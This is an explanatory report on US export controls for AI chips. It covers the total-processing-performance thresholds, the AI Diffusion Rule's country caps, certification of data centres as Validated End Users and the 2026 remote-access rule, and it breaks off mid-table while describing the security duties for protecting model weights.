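# Compute thresholds and certified secure data centres in AI chip export control

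## AI chip export controls and how computing power is counted

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centres install by the thousand. The usual reference point is the H100, a GPU designed by the US company Nvidia. A foreign company that wants such chips may need permission from the US government, and the decision depends on what the chip can do, where it is going, who will own it and how the owner will use it.

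The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations and decides on licence applications. A licence permits an exporter to send stated goods to a stated buyer. Most rules also specify how BIS officials should treat an application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under a "presumption of approval", they grant it unless there is a strong reason to refuse. "Case-by-case" review has no presumption either way. Some rules also contain licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying if the sale meets certain conditions.

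The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the chip controls mainly on military grounds. In its October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) argued that advanced chips and supercomputers help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, partly because AI models can improve the design and use of these weapons and systems. It added that China wants such models to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. Under a different president, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gave much the same reasons and added cyber-espionage and disinformation.

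The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a second job, which conflicts with its first. Its mission statement, printed under *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), includes promoting US leadership in strategic technology. Every refused sale costs an American company revenue and may send the buyer to a foreign competitor. A member of Congress raised this concern about the bureau's first chip rule, passing on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace the restricted American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern and wanted its controls to be as focused as possible.

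### What a rule can attach to

The simplest kind of rule applies to individual chips. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, which includes chips whose performance reaches a stated level. Servers and other computers that contain a listed chip are controlled too, so an exporter cannot avoid the controls by shipping the chip inside a machine. The controls can also cover foreign-made chips such as the H100, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Under what US law calls foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. It also claims authority over chips after the first sale, when an owner re-exports them to another country or transfers them to someone else in the same country.

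Most rules depend on a chip's destination as well as its performance. BIS sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. The October 2023 rule required a licence for listed chips going to D:5 countries, Macau and two wider groups of countries, except countries that also belonged to certain favoured groups. Officials were to apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval to the rest.

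BIS considers the buyer as well as the destination. If a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, the strict treatment applies even when the company takes delivery elsewhere. Otherwise, a Chinese company could easily get around the rule by opening a subsidiary in another country and taking delivery there. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, dates this requirement to November 2023, when the October rule took effect. BIS can also put individual foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts what exporters may send them.

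Finally, a rule can restrict exports based on their intended use. The October 2022 rule restricted exports for certain supercomputers and for making advanced chips, whatever the goods. Rules of this kind are the hardest to enforce. An exporter can check a chip's performance on its datasheet and see where a shipment is going, but the chip is used only after it is exported, so the exporter has to rely largely on what the buyer says.

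### Diversion and remote access

There are two ways for a company to get computing power that the rules would deny it. The first is diversion, in which chips end up in a place or with an owner that the rules do not allow. A buyer in a permitted country resells them, or a shell company orders them for someone else. Diversion is illegal, and it can be detected, at least in principle, because the chips are missing from the building where the exporter said they would be.

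With remote access, a customer in a restricted country rents time on chips over a network, sends in data and code, and gets back a trained model. The chips never leave the data centre, so an inspector would find them all in place. Controls on shipment do little about this, and the growth of cloud computing has made it easier, which is the reason BIS gave for its November 2026 rule on remote access. To detect diversion, officials need to know where the chips are, whereas to detect forbidden remote access they need to know who is using them. The data centre's operator is the best source of that information, but it earns money from the customer.

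### Total processing performance

A rule based on performance needs a unit. One commenter had complained to BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and in October 2023 the bureau rewrote the entry for AI chips, partly to simplify the arithmetic. The unit in the new text is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The computation in AI models consists very largely of this operation. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the figure on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied.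 A chip can process numbers with fewer bits faster, and multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable.

Under the rule's technical notes, if a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The figure must be for "dense" calculation, in which the chip performs every multiplication. Many AI chips can also run faster by skipping some of the zeros in a suitably arranged, or "sparse", set of numbers, and manufacturers often advertise this higher speed.

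The H100 shows why the second note is needed. Nvidia's datasheet lists the chip's speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. According to its footnote, this is the speed with sparsity, and the speed without it is half as high, or about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives about 15,800 TPP. Anyone who missed the footnote would get more than 31,000.

| Number format (H100, SXM version) | Datasheet speed, trillions per second | Dense speed | Bit length | TPP |
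|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 1,979 (sparse) | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit floating point or integer | 3,958 (sparse) | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit floating point | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The 8-bit and 16-bit formats give the same figure, since halving the size of the numbers doubles the speed. The 64-bit format, which scientists use for simulations, gives a much lower figure, which the rule ignores. "One H100" is slightly ambiguous. The 15,800 figure is for the SXM version, which plugs into a purpose-built server board. The PCIe version, a card for ordinary servers, is slower and comes to about 12,100.

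The October 2023 rule placed chips with 4,800 TPP or more, less than a third of the H100's total, in its most tightly controlled category. In a technical description of the H100, Nvidia (2022) put the dense 16-bit speed of the previous model, the A100, at 312 trillion operations per second. This equals 4,992 TPP, just above the threshold.

A buyer might try to stay below the TPP threshold by ordering more, smaller chips, so the rule has a second test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A chip with as little as 1,600 TPP falls into the same category if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19. A second, less strict category covers data-centre chips that fall somewhat below these figures. Chips that the manufacturer neither designs nor markets for data centres, such as gaming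 chips, fall outside both categories if they have less than 4,800 TPP.

TPP is a theoretical maximum. It leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and how well it works with thousands of others, both of which affect what an owner can do with it. It is useful to officials because anyone can calculate it from a public datasheet and add it up across chips. Dividing a data centre's total TPP by 15,800 gives its size in "H100-equivalents", whatever mixture of chips it contains.

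### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS issued most of these measures as interim final rules, which take effect first and collect public comments afterwards. Companies have objected to this. The bureau's answer is that six months' notice of the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a steady expansion of the controls since then, "albeit in fits and starts", and the fits and starts are easy to see when the measures stand in order:

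- 7 October 2022: BIS introduced the first controls on AI chips and the computers that contain them, aimed at China, along with controls on chip-making equipment.
- 17 October 2023: BIS adopted TPP and performance density, added more countries and began to look at where a buyer has its headquarters.
- April 2024: BIS corrected and clarified the 2023 rules, whose purpose, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained, was to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.
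- October 2024: BIS opened its Validated End User programme, which approves trusted buyers in advance, to data centres.
- 5 December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and to more goods made abroad.
- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip caps and security standards; exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.
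- 16 January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the companies that manufacture and package chips.
- May 2025: the new administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved certain chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200, from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau.
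- 31 May 2026: in guidance to exporters, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau still need a licence wherever they operate.
- 19 November 2026: BIS brought remote access under control, required licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order the same day. The November rule therefore uses the term "advanced SI semiconductors". A footnote explains that "SI" means "AI", so the term does not refer to a new and more powerful class of chip.

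### Thresholds, caps and standards

A threshold is a level above which some requirement begins. An exporter may need a licence for chips above 4,800 TPP, but a buyer can order any number of chips below that level if they also pass the density test. The January 2026 figure of 21,000 TPP is another threshold. BIS set a limit on memory speed alongside it, which suggests that the bureau did not think TPP sufficient by itself. An H100 is below both limits. The November 2026 rule applies a threshold to a whole data centre, or to several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement starts when the computing power going to customers from D:5 countries or Macau exceeds 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100-equivalents.

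A cap is the most that a country or company may receive in total. Crossing a threshold means applying and waiting for approval, which may well be granted. But once a cap is reached, a buyer can get no more chips until the period ends or the government raises the cap, however trustworthy the buyer is. Caps also take more work to run. An official can check a chip against a threshold with a simple calculation from its datasheet, but enforcing a cap requires adding up shipments from every seller over months or years.

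The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule started the argument over whether the United States should limit how many chips a country gets or set conditions on who may hold them. Microsoft put the choice in those terms in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, a few weeks after the rule came out. The company, which operates data centres in many of the affected countries, asked the new administration to drop the rule's "quantitative caps" but keep its "qualitative" provisions, under which advanced chips would go only to "certified, secure, and trusted datacenters".

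The AI Diffusion Rule had both caps and security standards, so Microsoft was asking for half of an existing rule. The November 2026 rule also combines a standard of conduct with a numerical threshold. It has no national caps, and data centres are expected to find out who their customers are and who owns them. The threshold of 12 million TPP determines when a data centre's business with those customers requires a licence.

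## The case for numerical limits

The caps that Microsoft wanted to remove came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in the last days of the Biden presidency as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Earlier controls had kept even small numbers of advanced chips away from China and a few other countries. Buyers in the rest of the world could still lawfully collect enough chips to train the most advanced AI models, and some of those chips could end up in China. Most of these buyers were ordinary customers in friendly countries, so a ban made little sense, and BIS instead limited how many chips they could have.

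### The limits in the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule extended the licence requirement for the most tightly controlled chips, including the H100, to every country. BIS then relaxed the requirement by different amounts for different countries.

Companies from eighteen partners faced almost no limits. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments worked to prevent diversion and whose companies would use AI to advance interests shared with the United States. A company from one of these places could buy any number of chips for use within the group if it certified, among other things, that it would not pass them to companies from outside the group. BIS kept the presumption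 of denial for arms-embargoed countries and Macau. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Brazil and Indonesia, formed a middle group, and BIS wrote most of its numerical limits for this group.

A buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence. One H100 has 15,832 TPP, so the limit equals 1,699 H100s. In a summary that The National (2025) quoted, the White House rounded this to 1,700 and said that such orders would not count against any national cap.

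For anything larger, the seller had to apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for the buyer's country over 2025 to 2027 reached a total of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100-equivalents, and would refuse after that. Every country in the group had the same cap. BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100 per cent if its government gave Washington satisfactory assurances that it would protect the chips.

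Companies that BIS had approved in advance as Validated End Users (VEUs) got separate and much larger chip allocations. A company from a middle-group country could apply for "national" status, which gave it its own allocation in each country where it operated. A company from the United States or one of the eighteen partners could apply for "universal" status, which let it build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Both statuses required companies to meet demanding security standards. Chips held by either type of company did not count against the host country's cap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, described this exemption as an incentive for foreign firms to adopt US standards.

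| Who could receive the chips | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Any one buyer, per calendar year, without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers in one middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| The same, after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| One national VEU in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
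| One national VEU in one country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | about 270,000 |
| One national VEU in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

For universal VEUs, BIS set limits as shares of a company's AI computing power instead of fixed amounts. No more than 25 per cent could be in middle-group countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. The amount allowed in each country therefore grew with the company's total. An American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could place up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia. To add another 7,000 there, it would have to install 93,000 elsewhere.

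### From a first order to the national cap

A Brazilian cloud company could start in 2025 by ordering 200 H100s. The order would come to 3.17 million TPP, just under the 3.2 million at which an exporter has to notify BIS of a shipment. The company would certify that its licence-free purchases for the year, from all sellers, were within the limit, and the exporter would send BIS the certificate. Over the following months the company could buy 1,499 more, the most the limit allows. The count would reset on 1 January. If the company bought the same number in 2026 and 2027, it would own about 5,100 H100s without anyone applying for a licence, and none of them would count towards Brazil's cap.

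Now suppose that in 2026 the company wins a large customer and needs 10,000 chips at once. The seller applies for a licence, attaches a purchase order and states the total, 158 million TPP. BIS presumes approval. The sale uses a fifth of Brazil's cap, and BIS adds it to a running total that it has promised to publish.

Other Brazilian buyers then take the rest. When the company comes back for another 8,000 chips, BIS refuses, although the company has broken no rule and nobody suspects it of anything. The company can wait until 2028 and hope for a new allocation, press the Brazilian government to offer the assurances that would double the cap, or apply to become a national VEU. It can also stop buying chips and rent them from an American cloud company with universal status. In February 2025 Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank,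 predicted in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the rule would push much of the middle group's business toward renting from such companies.

### Why officials wanted a number

Officials can check a numerical limit against sales records. An AI data centre needs thousands of chips that very few companies can make, and each sale leaves an invoice and a shipping record. Officials can add up the TPP from these records without entering a building or judging a customer's intentions. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given BIS far more of them. Before the rule, most companies outside China could buy the chips without a licence. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how a Chinese company could use one of these companies as an intermediary. BIS expected a worldwide licence requirement to give it "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced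 chips. Sales records are still limited, because they show the buyer and the delivery address but not where the chips are a year later.

BIS wrote that exporting advanced models, or the chips to make them, carried some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer was an approved company in an allied country with strong export controls. Security standards reduce that risk, but they can fail, and a cap limits how much is lost when they do. Harithas took the caps as an admission that the United States could not police every buyer, and so would try to reduce the number of surplus chips that might reach China. A host government might also seize a data centre. A company's security measures would do little to stop that, but a cap would limit how much the government could take.

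The cap limited losses less than it appears to, because many chips fell outside it. A country with three national VEUs could have had 960,000 H100-equivalents in their data centres in 2027, on top of the 50,000 allowed under the cap, and there was no national limit on licence-free purchases. In practice, the cap of 790 million TPP restricted only companies that wanted a lot of chips and had not gone through BIS's approval process. Restricting those companies is reasonable, but the cap covered much less than the whole country.

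BIS also wanted to keep the largest clusters of chips in the United States and partner countries. Developers had improved their models partly by using far more computing power to train them, and they planned to use many times more by the end of the decade. BIS therefore expected that a company without a very large cluster would be unable to train a leading model. It set the allocations for national VEUs about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it thought the leaders would need. The delay would give the US government time to study the dangers of each generation and develop safeguards before the means of producing it spread. Customers in the middle group could still use the leading models over a network without new restrictions.

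Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, gave a shorter version of this argument at a symposium in April 2025. According to *'Nvidia has done just fine'* (Combs, 2025), he argued that computing power was important to AI and that the United States and its allies had a great advantage in it, so "we should be careful where we send this".

Keeping that advantage at home would have required less change than the percentages suggest. Harithas, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity, and that the United States and its eighteen partners had more than three quarters. The industry as a whole therefore already met the 50 and 25 per cent limits. The limits would have started to constrain companies if they had begun to move construction abroad for cheap power and subsidies.

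The designers' last reason was bargaining power. In a paper for the research organisation RAND, listed under Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, Lennart Heim described the framework as using computing power as a "strategic leverage point" over the spread of AI. Scarcity creates the leverage. A government that wanted a second 50,000 H100-equivalents had to promise to protect them. A company that wanted 320,000 had to meet American security standards and, by Harithas's account, cut its supply chain ties to China. If buyers could already get as many chips as they could pay for, the US government would have to threaten to take something away to win such commitments.

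A month before the rule came out, Winter-Levy's *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024) described three competing visions for American export strategy: controlling the technology, promoting American products, and using chips as leverage over other governments. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which Winter-Levy co-wrote, called the rule a compromise between them. The rule would have kept the biggest clusters close to home, let most ordinary trade continue, and left room for deals.

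Fixed numbers also have an administrative advantage, which may be underrated. Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can review a licence application, and each can vote to refuse it or attach conditions. Disputes can in theory reach the president. A Carnegie paper warned that if officials had to review thousands of applications this way without an overall policy, the result would be "a recipe for exporting nothing at all". A published cap gives officials a default answer. It also gives companies some idea of what they will be able to buy, and BIS said it had published three years of allocations for that reason.

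### Carnegie's proposed revisions

The Carnegie article appeared on 8 May 2025, a week before exporters had to start complying with the rule. It argued for keeping limits on a broad middle group of countries, partly because smugglers move when controls tighten in one region. After the United States restricted sales to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. The article predicted that tighter controls there would move the trade again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. A rule that covers all of these places at once leaves smugglers with fewer alternatives.

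They thought several of the numbers were wrong, however, starting with the licence-free level of about 1,700 H100s. BIS had meant it for research and small-scale commercial use, which seldom need nearly that many. A company could also exceed it by setting up several shell organisations, each with its own allowance. BIS had foreseen some of this. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, noted in its comments on the rule that BIS had defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so openly related subsidiaries would share one allowance. But this only works if officials can identify the ultimate parent, which shell companies are set up to hide.

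Carnegie proposed starting at about 300 H100-equivalents and doubling the limit each year for three years, to 2,400, to allow for better chips. This is much stricter than the original limit at first but more generous by the end. A lower limit makes it harder, but not impossible, to split a large purchase among several companies. It also means more licence applications, which would go to the same officials whose limited time Carnegie was worried about.

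They thought 50,000 H100-equivalents would allow most countries a good deal of commercial use, since most data centres contain far fewer chips. They favoured a higher cap for India because it was large enough to reach the standard one quickly and because of its importance, with further increases available through an agreement between the two governments. They also wanted to add Israel, Switzerland and the remaining European Union members, including Poland, to the favoured partners, and to tell other countries that they could earn the same status.

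Finally, they would have dropped the 7 per cent rule. They saw little security value in it, since universal VEUs already had to meet strict standards and keep three quarters of their computing power in the United States and partner countries. The rule would also have been awkward for some companies. Oracle, an American cloud company, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and Harithas thought this would probably take it over the limit. But the 25 per cent rule alone would let the cloud company with a million H100-equivalents put 250,000 of them in one middle-group country, instead of 70,000. Anyone who values caps because they limit how much a single government could seize, or a single failure could expose, should be reluctant to drop the 7 per cent rule.

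### Were the numbers arbitrary?

Chip companies attacked the rule as soon as it came out. Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it a "200+ page regulatory morass", though Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that the published document had 168 pages. The Semiconductor Industry Association said BIS had written the rule without formally consulting the industry, and called the result "poorly calibrated" and "uninformed by accurate data".

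BIS said that it had based the allocations for national VEUs on "an extensive analysis" of the clusters needed to train the largest models and of how fast these would grow. But officials evidently chose convenient numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP. Dividing the allocations by 15,825, which is within a tenth of one per cent of the H100's TPP, gives exact round numbers. The allocation for the first quarter of 2025, 633,000,000 TPP, equals 40,000 chips. It then rises by 20,000 chips a quarter until early 2026, and by 50,000 a quarter for the rest of that year.

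A round number can be a reasonable limit. Officials who pick 50,000 need to show only that the right answer is close to it. For the country cap, BIS's test was whether buyers could develop "any AI models short of the frontier". By that test, the cap was fairly generous when BIS set it. Harithas compared it with the roughly 25,000 A100 chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. At 4,992 TPP each, those chips come to about 125 million TPP, less than a sixth of what the cap allowed. By this kind of comparison, the cap becomes less generous every year as chips improve and developers build larger clusters.

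The association had a stronger point about uniformity, since India and Luxembourg would have received the same amount. Equal caps are defensible on BIS's own reasoning, because BIS wanted to prevent dangerous concentrations of computing power, and 50,000 chips in one cluster can train the same model in either country. But the cap applied to each country's total, however the chips were distributed. In India, 50,000 chips spread across a hundred companies would have exhausted it, even with no cluster near the size that worried BIS. A limit on cluster size would have fitted the stated purpose better, but it would have been harder to check from sales records, which do not show how buyers connect the chips.

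A cap also changes how companies behave before they reach it. The association predicted that buyers would apply early and ask for more than they needed, both to secure a share and to keep competitors out, and that one large cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation. BIS's rules discouraged buyers from reserving shares they would not use, because every application needed a purchase order for actual chips and licences would normally expire after a year. But the purchase order could be conditional on the licence, so a company could still join the queue with little financial commitment. The large cloud company would probably have sought VEU status, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirmed that VEUs' chips would not count against the country's cap.

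The rule's method of counting computing power also had faults. Chips cross several borders during manufacture, and the association warned that BIS would count the same computing power each time, so that countries with chip factories would appear to exceed their caps. The rule contained a licence exception for manufacturing that kept such shipments out of the total, but the association considered it too narrow because it did not cover repair or refurbishment. Replacements for broken chips raised a similar problem. BIS said that chips would stop counting if they failed or if their owners lost or resold them, but it planned to measure progress towards the cap by adding up the licences it had issued. To subtract the broken chips, it would have needed owners to report them. A revised rule could have fixed these faults, but they make counting towards a cap less simple than its supporters suggest.

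### What became of the rule

The caps were never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS had set up a public table of the computing power it had licensed for each country, but its last update is dated 15 January 2025, the day the rule was published.

The rule itself remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a new rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO answered in May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). As the law firm Pillsbury explains, GAO held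 that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule covered by the Act, but that the planned rescission was not yet final enough to review.

BIS had meanwhile tried to write a replacement. It sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the old framework until the remote access rule of 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the framework's manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of US authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

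BIS dropped the worldwide limits and went back to restricting selected countries. The November rule restored the older licence requirements for the Gulf, Central Asia and other places, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Smuggling had spread beyond one region, much as Carnegie expected. The imaginary Brazilian company would now need a licence for its first 200 H100s, but would no longer face a national cap when it ordered 8,000 more.

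## The case for certified secure data centres

The imaginary Brazilian company lost its order for 8,000 chips because other buyers had used up the country's cap. Under a certification scheme, BIS would have asked who owned the company, who its customers were, who could enter the server halls and how it would account for the chips later. A company could buy as many chips as it needed if its answers satisfied BIS, and none otherwise.

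### Microsoft's argument

In February 2025 Microsoft praised the AI Diffusion Rule's security standards for data centres, which kept chips away from buyers who could not meet them, and its restrictions meant to stop adversaries from using advanced AI services. It also asked the administration to give the Commerce Department enough resources to apply these provisions. More resources would let officials approve companies faster and pursue illegal diversion.

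Microsoft's complaint was about the caps, which applied to countries it considered American friends, such as Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A business that moves its work to a cloud provider expects to grow there for years, so it needs confidence that the provider will have the capacity. Microsoft reported that customers in these countries had started to doubt this, and it predicted that they would turn to Chinese suppliers. If Microsoft is right, a cap can drive customers away long before a country reaches it.

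Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the argument to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, the day Carnegie published its proposals for revising the caps. In *Winning the AI race* (2025), he compared AI with telecommunications. American and European companies such as Lucent and Ericsson had set the international standards, but the Chinese company Huawei, helped by state subsidies, then built the networks of many developing countries. Smith expected whoever arrived first to win the competition in AI, and he said China was already offering developing countries subsidised chips. He repeated Microsoft's position on caps and standards but not its request for more resources at the Commerce Department, which is unfortunate because certification needs far more staff than counting does.

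Microsoft had an obvious interest in the outcome. As an American company, it could have escaped the national caps by gaining universal status. The limits that mattered to it were on how it spread its own computing power. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and expected to keep a "solid majority" of its computing power there, so the requirement to keep half at home was unlikely to constrain it much. The limits of 25 per cent for the whole middle group and 7 per cent for any one country were more likely to do so. Without those two limits, Microsoft would have faced only conditions that it was well placed to meet, unlike many of its smaller competitors.

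### The October 2024 programme

BIS created a way to certify data centres before it wrote any national caps. Its Validated End User (VEU) programme had previously covered buyers in China and India. In October 2024 BIS opened it to data centres through a Federal Register rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Data centres were eligible in any country to which exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips, except countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters could send an approved data centre chips, servers and most other controlled equipment it needed without applying for a licence each time.

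A cloud company in Qatar that wanted this status could apply itself or have an exporter apply on its behalf. Often one company owns a data centre's building, another guards it and a third owns the servers. The original rule left some doubt about which should apply, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later explained that the owner of the chips should. The owner would have to name the other companies involved, and BIS could ask it to get written assurances from them.

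The Qatari company would have to list its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented this or the circumstances were exceptional. It would also have to describe its business and corporate ties to any organisation on the main US restricted-party lists, such as the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists. For each site, it would have to explain how it controlled entry, monitored the building and decided which employees could reach the machines. BIS would also want a description of the network and the companies that serviced it, along with plans for keeping logs, handling security incidents and excluding prohibited suppliers. A cloud provider would also have to explain how it identified its customers and managed their access.

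The application had to state how much computing power each intended use required. This would help officials notice a company that ordered 20,000 chips for work that needed 2,000.

The company could not succeed without its government, even if it were well run. Qatar would have to approach the US Commerce and State Departments and assure them that the technology would stay safe and secure. US officials would also consider how good Qatar's own export controls were and whether it supported international export control agreements.

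The End-User Review Committee was responsible for the decision. According to BIS, its members come from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, and from other agencies when needed. The committee would review the company's record, its plans for using the technology and its ability to prevent misuse and diversion. It could inspect the site before deciding. If the committee refused, the company could still apply for ordinary licences.

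If the committee approved, BIS would send a letter listing what the company could receive and on what conditions. Under the rule, BIS could, for example, require the company to admit American inspectors and to deny access to anyone working for a country or organisation of concern. It could also forbid the company to supply such customers with computing power above a set threshold. This last condition would limit what a customer could use, instead of what a country could buy. Two years later, BIS added a similar limit to its general rules when it set the remote access threshold of 12 million TPP.

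Approval also brought continuing duties. The company could use the chips only at its approved sites and could not pass them to another company in Qatar. Every January and July it had to report its inventory, when the chips had arrived and who had received them, how it was using the computing power, and what each customer was doing with it. BIS could review the records on site and could suspend or withdraw the approval.

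### What the AI Diffusion Rule added

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divided the programme into universal and national status. Universal status was a single approval, but BIS wanted 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new site so that it could add the site to the public list. National status required a separate approval for each country. For companies from the middle group, it also depended on an arrangement between their government and the US government, and BIS could withdraw the status if either government cancelled the arrangement. Where one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval.

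More importantly, BIS set a minimum security standard for all applicants in its *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, which it added to the regulations with the AI Diffusion Rule. In October 2024, it had asked applicants to describe their security and left the committee to decide whether it was good enough. BIS took much of the guidelines' content from standards that American agencies had written for other purposes.

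For cybersecurity, BIS chose NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Data centres had to apply it at the level of FedRAMP High, the most demanding tier of the programme through which cloud companies qualify to hold US government data. BIS added nine further controls from the catalogue. An accredited outside assessor had to attest every year that the data centre complied. Operators also had to follow a guide to deploying AI systems from the National Security Agency (NSA) and related recommendations from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

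The physical requirements came partly from the Defense Department's criteria for building rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. BIS allowed no windows in the core server areas. Each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or a perimeter alarm system, with a response within 15 minutes.

BIS expected operators to vet everyone who could enter the data centre or use its systems. Operators were to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country or Macau. People who had worked for private companies from those places, such as a Chinese internet company, could still be hired, but only after extra vetting that looked into any continuing ties.

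The ownership rules were at least as strict. BIS checked for Chinese ownership, control or influence using a test from the manual that governs American contractors with access to classified information. Approved companies had to report almost all Chinese investment in them and stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Even a foreign company, such as an Indian cloud provider that wanted a large supply of Nvidia chips, would have had to apply the Treasury's restrictions on American investment in certain Chinese technologies to its own investments.

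Twice a year, each company had to account for its chips at every facility, including any it had lost, moved or resold and any that had failed. It had to agree a security plan with the chip supplier for each shipment, inspect the chips on arrival and report any theft or tampering within 30 days. It also had to make sure nobody could put discarded chips to a forbidden use. BIS barred approved companies from supporting Chinese military and intelligence bodies, or activities such as censorship and unlawful surveillance.

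Companies would have had until 15 January 2026 to meet the rule's requirements on cybersecurity, physical security and staff. National and universal status were due to be available well before then, so a company could have received chips for months before its main security duties began. The government gave up enforcing the rule before the deadline, so companies never had to meet these requirements.

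### Protecting models and keeping chips in place

BIS designed the guidelines to prevent the theft of model weights and the diversion of chips. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they largely determine what it can do. A thief can copy them over a network without removing the originals. A data centre's operator is usually a victim of weight theft and wants to prevent it, but in a case of diversion the operator may be the one selling the chips.

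| Duty in the guidelines | Where BIS took it from | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Give the weights of advanced models the highest security category | FIPS 199, a federal scheme for classifying information | Preventing model theft |
| Store weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data can leave | BIS's own text, alongside the NSA guide | Preventing model theft |
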